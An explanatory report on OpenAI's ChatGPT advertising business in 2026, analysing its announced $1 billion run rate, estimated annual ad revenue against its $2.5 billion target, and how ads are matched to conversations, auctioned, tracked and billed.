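# ChatGPT advertising as a fourth source of revenue for OpenAI before its planned 2027 IPO

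## What OpenAI announced in August 2026, and the background

On 31 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that its advertising business had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is revenue from a short period, such as a day, month or quarter, scaled up to twelve months, so it is not the revenue earned over an actual year. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the business reached that rate less than 200 days after launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using it, and ads were available in more than 40 countries.

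OpenAI went on to call advertising "one pillar" of a diversified business. The other three are subscriptions for consumers, products for enterprises, and APIs that customers pay for according to use. Advertising is the "fourth" source of revenue only in the sense that the list has four items. OpenAI does not number them, and its sentence mentions advertising first. The list also does not cover everything the company has tried. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also counts e-commerce, since OpenAI began letting users buy from merchants such as Etsy and Walmart inside ChatGPT in September 2025.

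Calling a type of revenue a "pillar" rather than a "source" implies that the company depends on it. OpenAI gave no figure for advertising's share of its sales. The phrase "a material share of the business" in the post refers to small and medium-sized firms among the advertisers, not to advertising's share of OpenAI's sales.

### Who pays OpenAI, and for what

Consumer subscriptions are the simplest of the four revenue lines: individuals pay a flat monthly fee for more than the free version of ChatGPT offers. In September 2026, the cheapest plan, Go, cost $8 a month in the US, Plus cost $20, and Pro cost $100 or $200, according to Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026). Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing* also lists a $500 Pro price. Go mostly adds more messages, uploads and images, and a longer memory. Stronger reasoning models start with Plus. Prices also vary by country, and in India Go launched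 at ₹399, roughly $4.40.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the number of weekly users at 800 million, of whom a reported 35 million, or a little over 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. The subscriber count is a year old and leaves out Go, and OpenAI now reports more than a billion weekly users, but the small share of subscribers explains why the company sought revenue from other users.

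Enterprise offerings are sold to organizations. OpenAI did not say exactly which products this category includes, but two obvious ones are ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise. Business is priced per seat, meaning one employee's access. A standard seat costs $20 a month billed annually or $25 billed monthly. A premium seat, with five times the usage, costs $100 or $125, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. Since 24 August 2026, new Business subscriptions have been limited to 200 paid seats, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business general FAQ* directs customers who need more to Enterprise. Enterprise prices are negotiated, and seat types and billing terms depend on each customer's agreement.

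OpenAI's API, or application programming interface, lets developers' software send requests to its models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of input or output text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of its most capable models, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens therefore costs 20 cents, split equally between input and output. The same request costs a fifth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, a small model listed at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. A developer's bill rises with use of its product, without a new contract, and stops if the product fails.

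Enterprise sales and the API partly overlap. Some Enterprise customers now also pay by the token, and OpenAI's published rate card for those agreements lists the same $10 and $50 prices for GPT-6 Astra as the API. In such cases, the main difference is whether the customer's staff use the model inside ChatGPT or the customer's own software calls it.

Advertising differs from all of these because the person using ChatGPT is not the one paying. Businesses pay OpenAI to show labelled messages next to ChatGPT's answers, either per thousand showings (the price is the CPM, or "cost per mille") or per click (the CPC, or "cost per click"). Users of the free version and Go see ads, while subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise do not. Go users also pay $8 a month, so OpenAI earns both subscription and advertising revenue from them.

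### From "last resort" to a product

For years, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded unenthusiastic about advertising but never promised to avoid it. In 2023, he told US legislators that he preferred subscriptions but would not rule out ads, as B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported.

Altman made his now widely quoted remark about ads a year later, at Harvard University in May 2024. According to SmarterX's account of the conversation, he admitted a personal bias, saying "I hate ads", called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and concluded, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) confirms the month of the visit.

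Altman's objection was partly a matter of taste, and he has also talked about hating ads "as an aesthetic choice". But his argument about incentives deserves more attention than the "last resort" line gets. He said at Harvard that ads tend to "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with those of the company providing the service. People who pay for answers are the company's customers, but when it shows ads next to free answers, the users are partly what it is selling. On another occasion, quoted by Search Engine Land, Altman said he liked that people who pay for ChatGPT know advertisers have not influenced what they read.

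He later softened his position, saying there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be "a net win to the user", though he did not yet know what it was.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI made its formal decision to put ads in ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes the earlier delay, including a "code red" on 2 December 2025 that shifted the company's resources to improving ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, announced a US test for the free and Go tiers "in the coming weeks". She brought Go to the US the same day and published principles for the ads, including that they would not influence answers. The post also contains an early version of the August wording, that OpenAI believed in "a diverse revenue model where ads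 can play a part".

OpenAI's public reason for introducing ads was access. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a panel in Davos five days later that the mission was AI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", in a session covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Critics pointed to the company's losses. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) tied the reversal to internal documents, obtained by the news site The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. The two explanations are compatible, because free users cost money to serve and, as their number grows, OpenAI needs more money from other sources. OpenAI made a similar point when the test began, writing that the free and Go tiers need "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment"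 and that ads help fund it.

The test began on 9 February 2026, the date on OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It covered logged-in adults in the US. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Small firms could not yet advertise because OpenAI asked brands in the pilot to spend at least $200,000, according to an Adweek report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026).

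On 26 March OpenAI said that pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand would start within weeks. That month it claimed annualized ad revenue of $100 million, a tenth of the August figure, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*.

The change that probably mattered most for the number of advertisers came on 5 May, when OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced a test version of Ads Manager. Businesses can use this self-service tool to register, enter payment details, set a budget and a bid, upload an ad and watch the results. Until then, buyers had gone through OpenAI's sales staff, an agency or a technology partner. OpenAI also introduced pay-per-click bidding that day; the pilot had started with CPM only. The tool was at first for businesses in the United States, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*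 (2026).

By 11 August, ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August, OpenAI opened Ads Manager to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

OpenAI's dates fit the "less than 200 days" claim. Counting from 9 February, day 200 was 28 August, so the run rate must have passed $1 billion by about then, a few days before the announcement. OpenAI's updates on the test had named nine countries by 11 August, but twenty days later the total was over 40. Either most of the additions were only weeks old or OpenAI had been adding countries without announcing them. If they were new, they can have contributed little to the $1 billion run rate, which would mostly reflect the US and a handful of other markets.

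### How the press read it

OpenAI's August post does not mention a stock market listing or the company's valuation, but reporters added both within hours. The listing would be an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before a US IPO, a company files a prospectus on Form S-1, disclosing its finances and risks.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described a company under growing pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before its IPO. It said the IPO could come before the end of 2026, though it is now expected in 2027. It also said ads were still only a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The article mistakenly referred to "more than 40 new countries"; OpenAI gave that number as the total. Lee (2026), writing in the Korean daily Financial News and drawing on CNBC, cited the same valuation and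 IPO to explain why OpenAI was building up ads alongside subscriptions and enterprise services.

The link between ads and an IPO was not new in August. On the day of the January decision, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connected ads with a push to diversify revenue before a potential IPO. This is a reasonable and consistent interpretation of OpenAI's motives, but it comes from the press.

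The coverage also made OpenAI's claim sound stronger than it was. Lee wrote that OpenAI described the $1 billion as a milestone that "proves" a diversified business model, and EMARKETER wrote that OpenAI was presenting the news as proof. The word "proves" is not in OpenAI's post and may come from a statement to CNBC or from translation. In the post, OpenAI makes only the vaguer, more defensible claim that advertising is one pillar among several.

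MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came several days after advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads were not performing for them. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise to its 2004 IPO, called the announcement "thirsty". His *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) concludes that OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success but is in a different situation.

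### What would make it a pillar

Whether advertising counts as a fourth source of revenue for OpenAI depends on more than its run rate. It depends on what the $1 billion figure measures and how far that is from recognized revenue, the revenue a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. It also depends on how OpenAI chooses which ad to show, how it sells the space and what it charges. Advertisers will keep paying only if the ads produce incremental sales, meaning sales that would not have happened without the ad.

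Even if the ads work, investors need to know how much they diversify a company that already has three larger sources of revenue, and what they cost to run, before deciding what advertising adds to the value of the shares. OpenAI hopes for far more than $1 billion. It has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and investors need to judge whether that forecast is plausible. They also need to consider that users may lose trust in answers shown beside ads, as Altman worried in 2024, and that the law may restrict what OpenAI can do with users' conversations.

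## What the $1 billion figure measures

The calculation behind a run rate takes one line:

Run rate = revenue in the period × (365 ÷ days in the period)

Companies usually annualize a month's revenue by multiplying it by 12, and a quarter's by multiplying it by 4. A rate of $1 billion a year is therefore $250 million a quarter, about $83 million a month, or about $2.7 million a day. OpenAI could truthfully have announced its $1 billion after earning any one of those amounts in the matching period. But $2.7 million on a single good day would be much weaker evidence of a business than $250 million over three months.

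OpenAI did not state in its August post what period the figure was based on. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, the figure is current monthly ad revenue multiplied by 12. That is probably right, since it is the common method. However, the month cannot have been the whole of August, because OpenAI had passed the $1 billion run rate by about 28 August. Presumably OpenAI used a rolling thirty days or scaled up revenue from part of August.

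OpenAI also declined to comment on how it calculates its company-wide run rate, Forlini (2026) wrote in December in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

### How much the choice of period changes

The period used to calculate a run rate matters much more for a business that is growing quickly than for one with flat sales. Suppose that ChatGPT's ad revenue grew by the same percentage every day from late March, when OpenAI claimed a run rate of $100 million, to the end of August, when it claimed $1 billion. On 31 August, the run rate could correctly be given as $1 billion based on that day's revenue, about $810 million based on the last thirty days, or about $560 million based on the last three months. The longer periods give lower figures because they include earlier days, when revenue was lower.

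The run rate can also understate OpenAI's ad revenue. If the $1 billion figure is based on thirty days of revenue, the business was already earning at a rate of about $1.2 billion a year by the end of that period. If growth continues, revenue over the next twelve months will exceed the run rate. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* makes this point and calls the measure a useful projection for young businesses that are growing consistently. It contrasts them with sellers of seasonal products, such as an ice cream brand that bases its projections on July.

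OpenAI told AdExchanger that the $1 billion run rate excludes the free credits for ChatGPT ads that it had given many advertisers over several months, so the figure covers only money advertisers paid. If OpenAI had counted the credits as sales, part of the run rate would have been its own money.

A smaller problem is that the abbreviation ARR is ambiguous. Dave Dugan, OpenAI's vice president of global ad solutions, told Digiday that the business had reached "$1 billion in ARR". ARR can stand for annualized run rate, but it usually means annual recurring revenue, a measure that suits subscriptions because most renew automatically. Advertising revenue does not recur in that sense, because advertisers can pause their campaigns at any time.

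### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI has given four run rates for ads. The pilot passed $100 million six weeks after launch, or around 23 March, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026). The $1 billion figure followed in late August. In early December, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said at an AI industry event that ads were at $2 billion before the holidays and rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

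| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Equivalent revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $0.27 million |
| Late August | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

The March figure is an annual run rate, which is easily mistaken for revenue already earned. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report as suggesting that OpenAI "banked over $100 million" from the pilot in six weeks. If the pilot had earned at an annual rate of $100 million from its first day, it would have brought in $11.5 million in six weeks. Revenue started from zero, so the actual total was probably closer to $6 million.

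Percentage growth in the run rate slowed after August, but dollar growth sped up. Between March and August the run rate doubled about every seven weeks, adding $900 million in 23 weeks. If the $2 billion figure dates from just before Thanksgiving, the next doubling took roughly twelve weeks and added $1 billion. Percentage growth normally slows as a business gets bigger, so extending an early growth rate very far is unreliable. Had the earlier pace continued, the run rate would have reached about $3.4 billion by Thanksgiving instead of $2 billion.

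### What happened on Cyber Monday

The last increase in the series, from $2 billion to $3 billion, is the most questionable. EconoTimes pointed out that brands usually spend more on promotion and compete harder for ad space on Cyber Monday, and that the timing leaves open whether the new pace would last.

If Friar's $3 billion is an extrapolation from that one day, OpenAI earned about $8.2 million from ads on 30 November, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the $2 billion rate. The $1 billion increase in the run rate would then reflect only $2.7 million in additional revenue.

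The jump almost disappears when the run rate is calculated over a longer period. Six ordinary days plus Cyber Monday give a run rate of $2.14 billion, while 29 ordinary days plus Cyber Monday give $2.03 billion.

If Friar was instead describing a full week at the higher level, the evidence is better, because OpenAI would have earned about $58 million that week rather than $41 million. But a week ending on Cyber Monday also includes Black Friday, so the ice cream comparison, which was a bit unfair to OpenAI in August, fits here. A run rate from the second half of January, when shops have mostly finished their promotions, would be a much better measure of how large the business has become, and $2 billion is the safer figure until then.

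### What OpenAI will probably earn from ads in 2026

None of these figures is recognized revenue, but together they allow a rough estimate of it. The estimate assumes zero revenue at launch on 9 February, then a run rate of $100 million on 23 March, $1 billion on 31 August and $2 billion on 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. It also assumes that the rate stays at $2 billion for the rest of the year.

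The last assumption is how the run rate grew between the known dates. If it grew in a straight line, the average is the midpoint of the two run rates. From March to August that is $550 million, and the 161 days between those dates are 44% of a year, so revenue is $243 million. If it grew exponentially, by a constant percentage, more of the increase came late, which lowers the average. The average is then the difference between the two run rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For March to August that is $900 million ÷ 2.303, or $391 million, so revenue is $172 million. Exponential growth cannot start from zero, so both columns below use a straight line for the first six weeks.

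| Period | Days | Straight lines | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 23 March | 42 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 23 March to 31 August | 161 | $243 million | $172 million |
| 31 August to 25 November | 86 | $353 million | $340 million |
| 25 November to 31 December | 36 | $197 million | $197 million |
| Total for 2026 | 325 | $799 million | $715 million |

If every day from 25 November to New Year's Eve matched Cyber Monday, the totals would rise by about $100 million, to roughly $900 million and $815 million, which are close to their upper limits.

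The dates are guesses, but the estimate does not depend much on them. If OpenAI reached $2 billion at the end of October, the total rises by less than $40 million. The choice of period matters a bit more. If each run rate was based on the previous thirty days, it describes the middle of that period, so the whole curve should move two weeks earlier, which adds about $80 million. A sensible range is therefore $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. OpenAI's ad revenue for all of 2026 will probably be less than the $1 billion it announced in August.

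Digiday's similar estimate for the first eight months, around $330 million, looks too high. It matches an annual revenue rate that rises steadily from zero on 1 January, but the ads began in February and were still earning only $100 million a year in late March. The assumptions above give $180 million to $250 million by the end of August.

### Did OpenAI hit its $2.5 billion target?

OpenAI's forecast of $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 became public in April. Whether the company is meeting it depends on what the figure measured, which news reports have not always made clear.

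Axios, which broke the story, wrote that OpenAI expected to generate the money "this year" and listed it as the first in a series of yearly revenue figures running to 2030. That describes calendar-year revenue, and AdExchanger and The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* also treat it that way.

The other reading comes from looser wording in August, when EMARKETER referred to a $2.5 billion goal "by the end of 2026". That could mean the run rate on 31 December. The article's headline did not distinguish run rate from revenue, and suggested that the announcement had brought the target closer. But in the same article, EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliot said that if OpenAI was only now reaching a $1 billion run rate, "rather than actual revenue", then meeting the target for 2026 was "all but impossible".

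The evidence strongly suggests that the $1 billion figure measures revenue for the year, but the figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors.

On that reading, OpenAI will fall far short, since an estimate of $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion is roughly a third of $2.5 billion. Digiday calculated in August that reaching the target would require an average of more than $541 million a month from September to December and a run rate of about $12 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's run rate in November was $2 billion. To make up the difference after 25 November, it would have to earn more than $50 million a day, over six times what it seems to have earned on Cyber Monday.

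If the target was a year-end run rate, OpenAI would need to finish December 25% above its level before the holidays, which is quite possible. The same sales are therefore either a large miss or a near hit, depending on what the target measured. A reader who sees "$3 billion" beside "$2.5 billion" could easily conclude that OpenAI has beaten its forecast, but this would be comparing a run rate with a target for annual revenue.

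Few advertising products earn several hundred million dollars in their first eleven months, so missing the target does not make the business a failure. The miss casts more doubt on the forecast, which OpenAI was showing to investors within about two months of launching the ads.

### The same check on the whole company

OpenAI's run rates can be checked against its total revenue, because some quarterly figures are available. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. That is about $27 billion when multiplied by four. Yet Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in July. How could the annualized figure be $27 billion in the spring and $40 billion only weeks later?

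Growth within the quarter explains part of the gap. An annual rate calculated from April-to-June revenue reflects the average pace over those three months, which is roughly the pace in mid-May. Revenue grew about 18% from the first quarter, when it was $5.7 billion. At that pace, the run rate would have been around $29 billion at the end of June and $31 billion a month later, which still leaves a gap of $9 billion.

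Sales then seem to have accelerated. Sacra reports that by mid-August the company's run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, and the run rate for enterprise sales, which make up more than half of revenue, had risen 50%. A 35% increase would take $29 billion to about $39 billion, nearly closing the gap to $40 billion, but by mid-August rather than in July.

Another possible explanation is a difference in how revenue is counted, which had a large effect on OpenAI's reported figures in the autumn. In late September Axios reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion, though no customers had left. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales made through partners such as cloud providers. When a customer pays a cloud provider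 $100 for an AI service, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

If the July figure was inflated in the same proportion, its equivalent under OpenAI's normal accounting would be about $29 billion, and there would be no gap to explain. Either faster growth or a change of accounting method would therefore account for nearly all of the difference, and it is impossible to tell from the July figure alone which one is responsible.

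Later figures point to growth. If OpenAI's run rate, measured by its usual method, rose from $29 billion at the end of June to almost $50 billion in September, it would have been about $38 billion in mid-August, close to what Sacra's percentages imply. OpenAI also told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. The $50 billion figure is consistent with the company's projection, cited by EconoTimes, of about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. Revenue was $12.4 billion in the first half. An average annual rate of $40 billion in the third quarter and $50 billion in the fourth would add $22.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion.

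This is mildly reassuring about the ad figures. OpenAI's run rates seem to describe real sales once they follow its normal accounting, but they are still poor predictors. At the end of November the company's run rate was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. Extending the summer's growth into the autumn would have given a far higher number.

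### Questions to ask of any run rate

OpenAI will publish more of these figures before it lists its shares, and other AI companies publish them too. A reader can ask the same things of each:

- Which dates did the company scale up? "Annualized" with no period attached could mean a quarter or one afternoon.
- Was there a holiday, a product launch or a price change in that period?
- Whose money does the figure include? OpenAI sells some of its ads through agencies and technology partners, and its August post leaves open whether the $1 billion is what advertisers paid or what OpenAI kept.
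- Do customers have to choose to pay again? Advertisers do, every time they set a budget.
- Is the other number in the comparison also a run rate? If it is a year's revenue, the comparison is wrong.
- What did the company record in its accounts for the same months?

OpenAI's accounts could eventually provide a fairly sharp test of the $1 billion figure from August. If the figure was sound and growth was reasonably smooth, OpenAI should have earned between $200 million and $250 million from ChatGPT ads in the third quarter of 2026. If its prospectus reports advertising separately and shows much less than that, the $1 billion figure was probably based on an unusually good few days.

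## How ChatGPT ads are chosen, sold and priced

Suppose a small American shop wants to sell trail-running shoes. In Ads Manager, the owner creates a campaign with a goal, a budget, dates and locations. Within the campaign, the owner sets up an ad group with a maximum bid and "context hints" describing the conversations, topics or keywords where the shoes might be relevant. The ad has a headline, a short description, an image, the shop's name and logo, and a link to its website, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI checks the ad against its policies before it can appear.

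### Which conversations can carry an ad

According to OpenAI's FAQ for users, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, people can see ads only if they are on the Free or Go plan, they are in a country where ads run, and OpenAI has not identified their account as belonging to someone under 18. Free users who turn ads off get fewer daily messages and lose tools such as image generation. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads.

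OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics. The runner's question about shoes can carry ads, but if the runner mentions a torn ligament, the conversation could count as personal health and become ineligible. OpenAI does not accept political ads, and advertisers in fields such as health and finance must meet extra criteria.

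OpenAI's age check relies partly on predicting a user's age from signals such as the times of day when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. The FAQ gives no error rate for that prediction or for the filter on sensitive subjects.

OpenAI soon relaxed some of its original limits. In February, it showed no ads to logged-out users, after image generation or in its Atlas browser, according to TechInformed. By May, US advertisers could reach logged-out users, Digiday reported. OpenAI shows those users only ads suitable for all ages. In October, it announced a format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image.

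### Matching the ad to the conversation

OpenAI compares the conversation with each ad's headline, description, landing page and context hints. The hints are looser than the keywords advertisers buy on a search engine. The shop can give "trail half marathons" as a hint, but it cannot require its ad to appear in every conversation about them.

OpenAI chooses ads using the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. If the user has ad personalization on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. A runner who mentioned her wide feet last month might see an ad for a wide-fitting shoe without bringing them up again. OpenAI gives no detail on which parts of past chats affect ad selection, or how much. It did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

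In October OpenAI published an engineering account of its ad system. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then looks for ads with similar embeddings. In another step, a language model with extra training interprets the conversation and proposes ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model considers several messages together, which helps when a user gives a budget in one message and the terrain in another. The ad system runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in it does not delay the reply.

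ChatGPT has not always matched ads well to topics. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described ads that drew clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into problems after the click.

### The auction

If several ads are eligible, OpenAI ranks them by a combination of factors, including relevance and the advertisers' bids. In its guide for advertisers, as of late October, OpenAI called this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so an advertiser can bid what a click is worth to it with little risk of overpaying.

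OpenAI has not published its formula, but ad auctions commonly multiply the bid by a relevance score. Say the shoe shop bids $4 per click and scores 0.9, while a department store bids $5 and scores 0.6. The shoe shop wins by 3.6 to 3.0 despite its lower bid. A bid of $3.33 (3.0 ÷ 0.9) would have matched the department store, so the shoe shop pays about that much per click.

By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the sentence about the second-price auction from the same guide. The edit may have been tidying, but that sentence was the most informative one OpenAI had offered about its pricing. An auction still sets the prices, since OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* refers to one, but advertisers can no longer learn from the guide which price the winner pays. If winners now paid their own bids, the shop would pay $4 instead of $3.33, or 20% more, at least until it lowered its bids.

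OpenAI's help pages also omit the weight given to relevance and any minimum price. A minimum could matter a lot in a new market, because the shop may be the only suitable bidder in many conversations.

### What the user sees and the advertiser learns

The winning ad is labeled and appears below ChatGPT's answer, separate from the text. Only one ad unit appears at a time, though it can hold several images. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad, but a user who wants to ask about it can share it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu.

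OpenAI is trying out more elaborate ad formats. The image-generation ad, introduced in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), shows several pictures from one advertiser and disappears when the user's own image is ready. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Clicking one of these ads opens a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. Advertisers can see messages sent to them this way, an exception to OpenAI's rule that they do not see what users write.

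With an ordinary ad, a click takes the runner to the shop's website. If she buys shoes two days later, the shop will want to know whether the ad contributed to the sale, and OpenAI offers two tools for that. One is the Pixel, which is code that the shop adds to its web pages. OpenAI adds an identifier to the ad's link, and the Pixel saves it in a cookie in the runner's browser. When she pays, the Pixel sends the identifier and a record of the sale to OpenAI, which matches them to the click.

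The second tool, the Conversions API, sends the same kind of report from the shop's server instead of the customer's browser. This helps when a browser fails to send the report. OpenAI's *Conversions API* gives the example of a purchase that the shop's own systems have confirmed. A shop can use both tools if it gives each sale the same ID in both, so that OpenAI does not count the sale twice.

If the reference code is missing, OpenAI has other ways to link a sale to an ad. The Pixel can detect contact details that a customer types into a form and convert them into a scrambled code, or hash, before sending them. The same email address always produces the same hash, so hashes can be matched without revealing the address. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, this feature is now on by default for new website Pixels, and OpenAI planned to extend it to existing ones on 17 August unless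 advertisers opted out. OpenAI may also estimate some conversions from patterns in other sales, so its totals can include sales that it never traced to a particular click.

The shop's report shows impressions (the number of times the ad appeared), clicks, spending, average prices and conversions (purchases or other actions the shop chose to track). It does not show who saw the ad or what they were discussing.

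### From catalogs to customer lists

A shop with 5,000 products can upload a product feed, a catalog with details of each item, and create one ad template instead of writing an ad for each product. OpenAI's *Product Feeds* explains that the system fills in the details when it shows the ad. OpenAI says in *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds* that these ads have been among the strongest performers so far, but gives no figures there.

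OpenAI's August announcement listed custom audiences among its tools but didn't describe them. On other advertising platforms, a custom audience is usually a group built from the advertiser's own data, such as a list of past customers. The shop could then show those people a new model, or exclude them and pay only to reach new people. The practitioner's guide *OpenAI Ads Setup & Conversion Tracking* says that advertisers build audiences in Ads Manager alongside campaigns and ads, and that OpenAI's developer documents say almost nothing about this work. If custom audiences work as they do elsewhere, they bring in information from outside ChatGPT, whereas the FAQ tells users that ads rely on information that "stays within ChatGPT".

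### Paying for showings, clicks or sales

Advertisers choose one of three goals, and the choice affects how they pay:

- **Views:** The advertiser pays for showings, at a price per thousand (CPM).
- **Clicks:** The advertiser pays for each valid click (CPC).
- **Conversions:** OpenAI looks for people likely to buy, sign up or take some other chosen action, but still bills by showing or by click.

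Advertisers who choose the conversions option pay per click, not per sale. The advertiser sets a "bid cap", the most it is willing to bid for a conversion, and OpenAI turns that into a bid in the auction by predicting how likely a conversion is. If a shop's cap is $40 and OpenAI expects 5% of clicks to lead to a sale, the shop can bid $2 per click. But if the shop pays $2 per click and only 2% of those clicks lead to a sale, it has paid $100 per sale, and OpenAI keeps the full amount.

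The three options divide the risk differently. When OpenAI sells showings, it gets paid even if everyone ignores the ad. When it sells clicks, an ad too dull or badly matched to be clicked takes up space and earns nothing. If it charged only for completed sales, OpenAI would also earn nothing from clicks that don't lead to a purchase, even when the reason is the advertiser's slow website or overpriced shoes.

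OpenAI has good reasons to accept more of this risk. It has data from every campaign, so it can predict clicks far better than a shop placing its first ad. A large brand may spend $200,000 to find out whether a new medium works, but a small firm usually cannot. Advertisers had also worried about how little performance data ChatGPT offered, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* argues that bidding for conversions could attract more of them. OpenAI says most campaigns used click or outcome-based bidding by late August, though a few big brands buying showings could still provide much of the revenue.

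The last step, charging per sale, has not become a standard option. The Keyword, a marketing news site, reported a pilot with selected advertisers, but according to OpenAI's help pages, the company does not bill per conversion for its conversion campaigns.

OpenAI has even nudged advertisers back toward paying for showings. When it launched conversion campaigns in July, it billed only by click, Search Engine Land reported. On its help page, OpenAI now recommends billing by showing and warns that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". One reason is that billing by showing lets OpenAI optimize for, and count, purchases by people who saw the ad but never clicked it. Some of them would have bought anyway, so counting their purchases can overstate how well the ads work.

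Since August, OpenAI has preselected a strategy called Maximize results for eligible new ad groups. It sets bids automatically to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows, with no guaranteed cost for each one. Advertisers can change the strategy, but a beginner who accepts the default controls only the total spent, not the price of each result.

OpenAI bills advertisers after their ads run. If an advertiser pays by card, OpenAI charges the card whenever unpaid spending reaches a threshold, which might be $25 for a new advertiser, and charges any remainder at the end of the month. The threshold can rise with successful payments. A daily budget is an average, so a shop that sets $30 may spend up to $60 in one day but no more than $210 in a week. OpenAI generally gives no refund for disappointing sales, according to its *Billing & Payment*.

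### How prices have changed since February

OpenAI reportedly cut the minimum spend for its ChatGPT ads pilot from $200,000 to $50,000 in the spring. In May, it removed the minimum for US businesses that use Ads Manager.

The price of showings seems to have fallen too, though the evidence is thinner. In May the default maximum bid was still $60 per thousand showings, according to PPC Land. That spring, The Keyword reported that some partners were already getting rates of $25 to $35. A maximum bid can be higher than the price paid, so these figures don't prove that prices halved, but they suggest that some buyers were paying well under $60.

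In May, OpenAI suggested a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, and it still did in mid-November. According to The Keyword, that puts ChatGPT roughly level with Google Search for general categories. OpenAI doesn't publish an average price per click or per ad shown. Its *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers says the company has no performance benchmarks yet.

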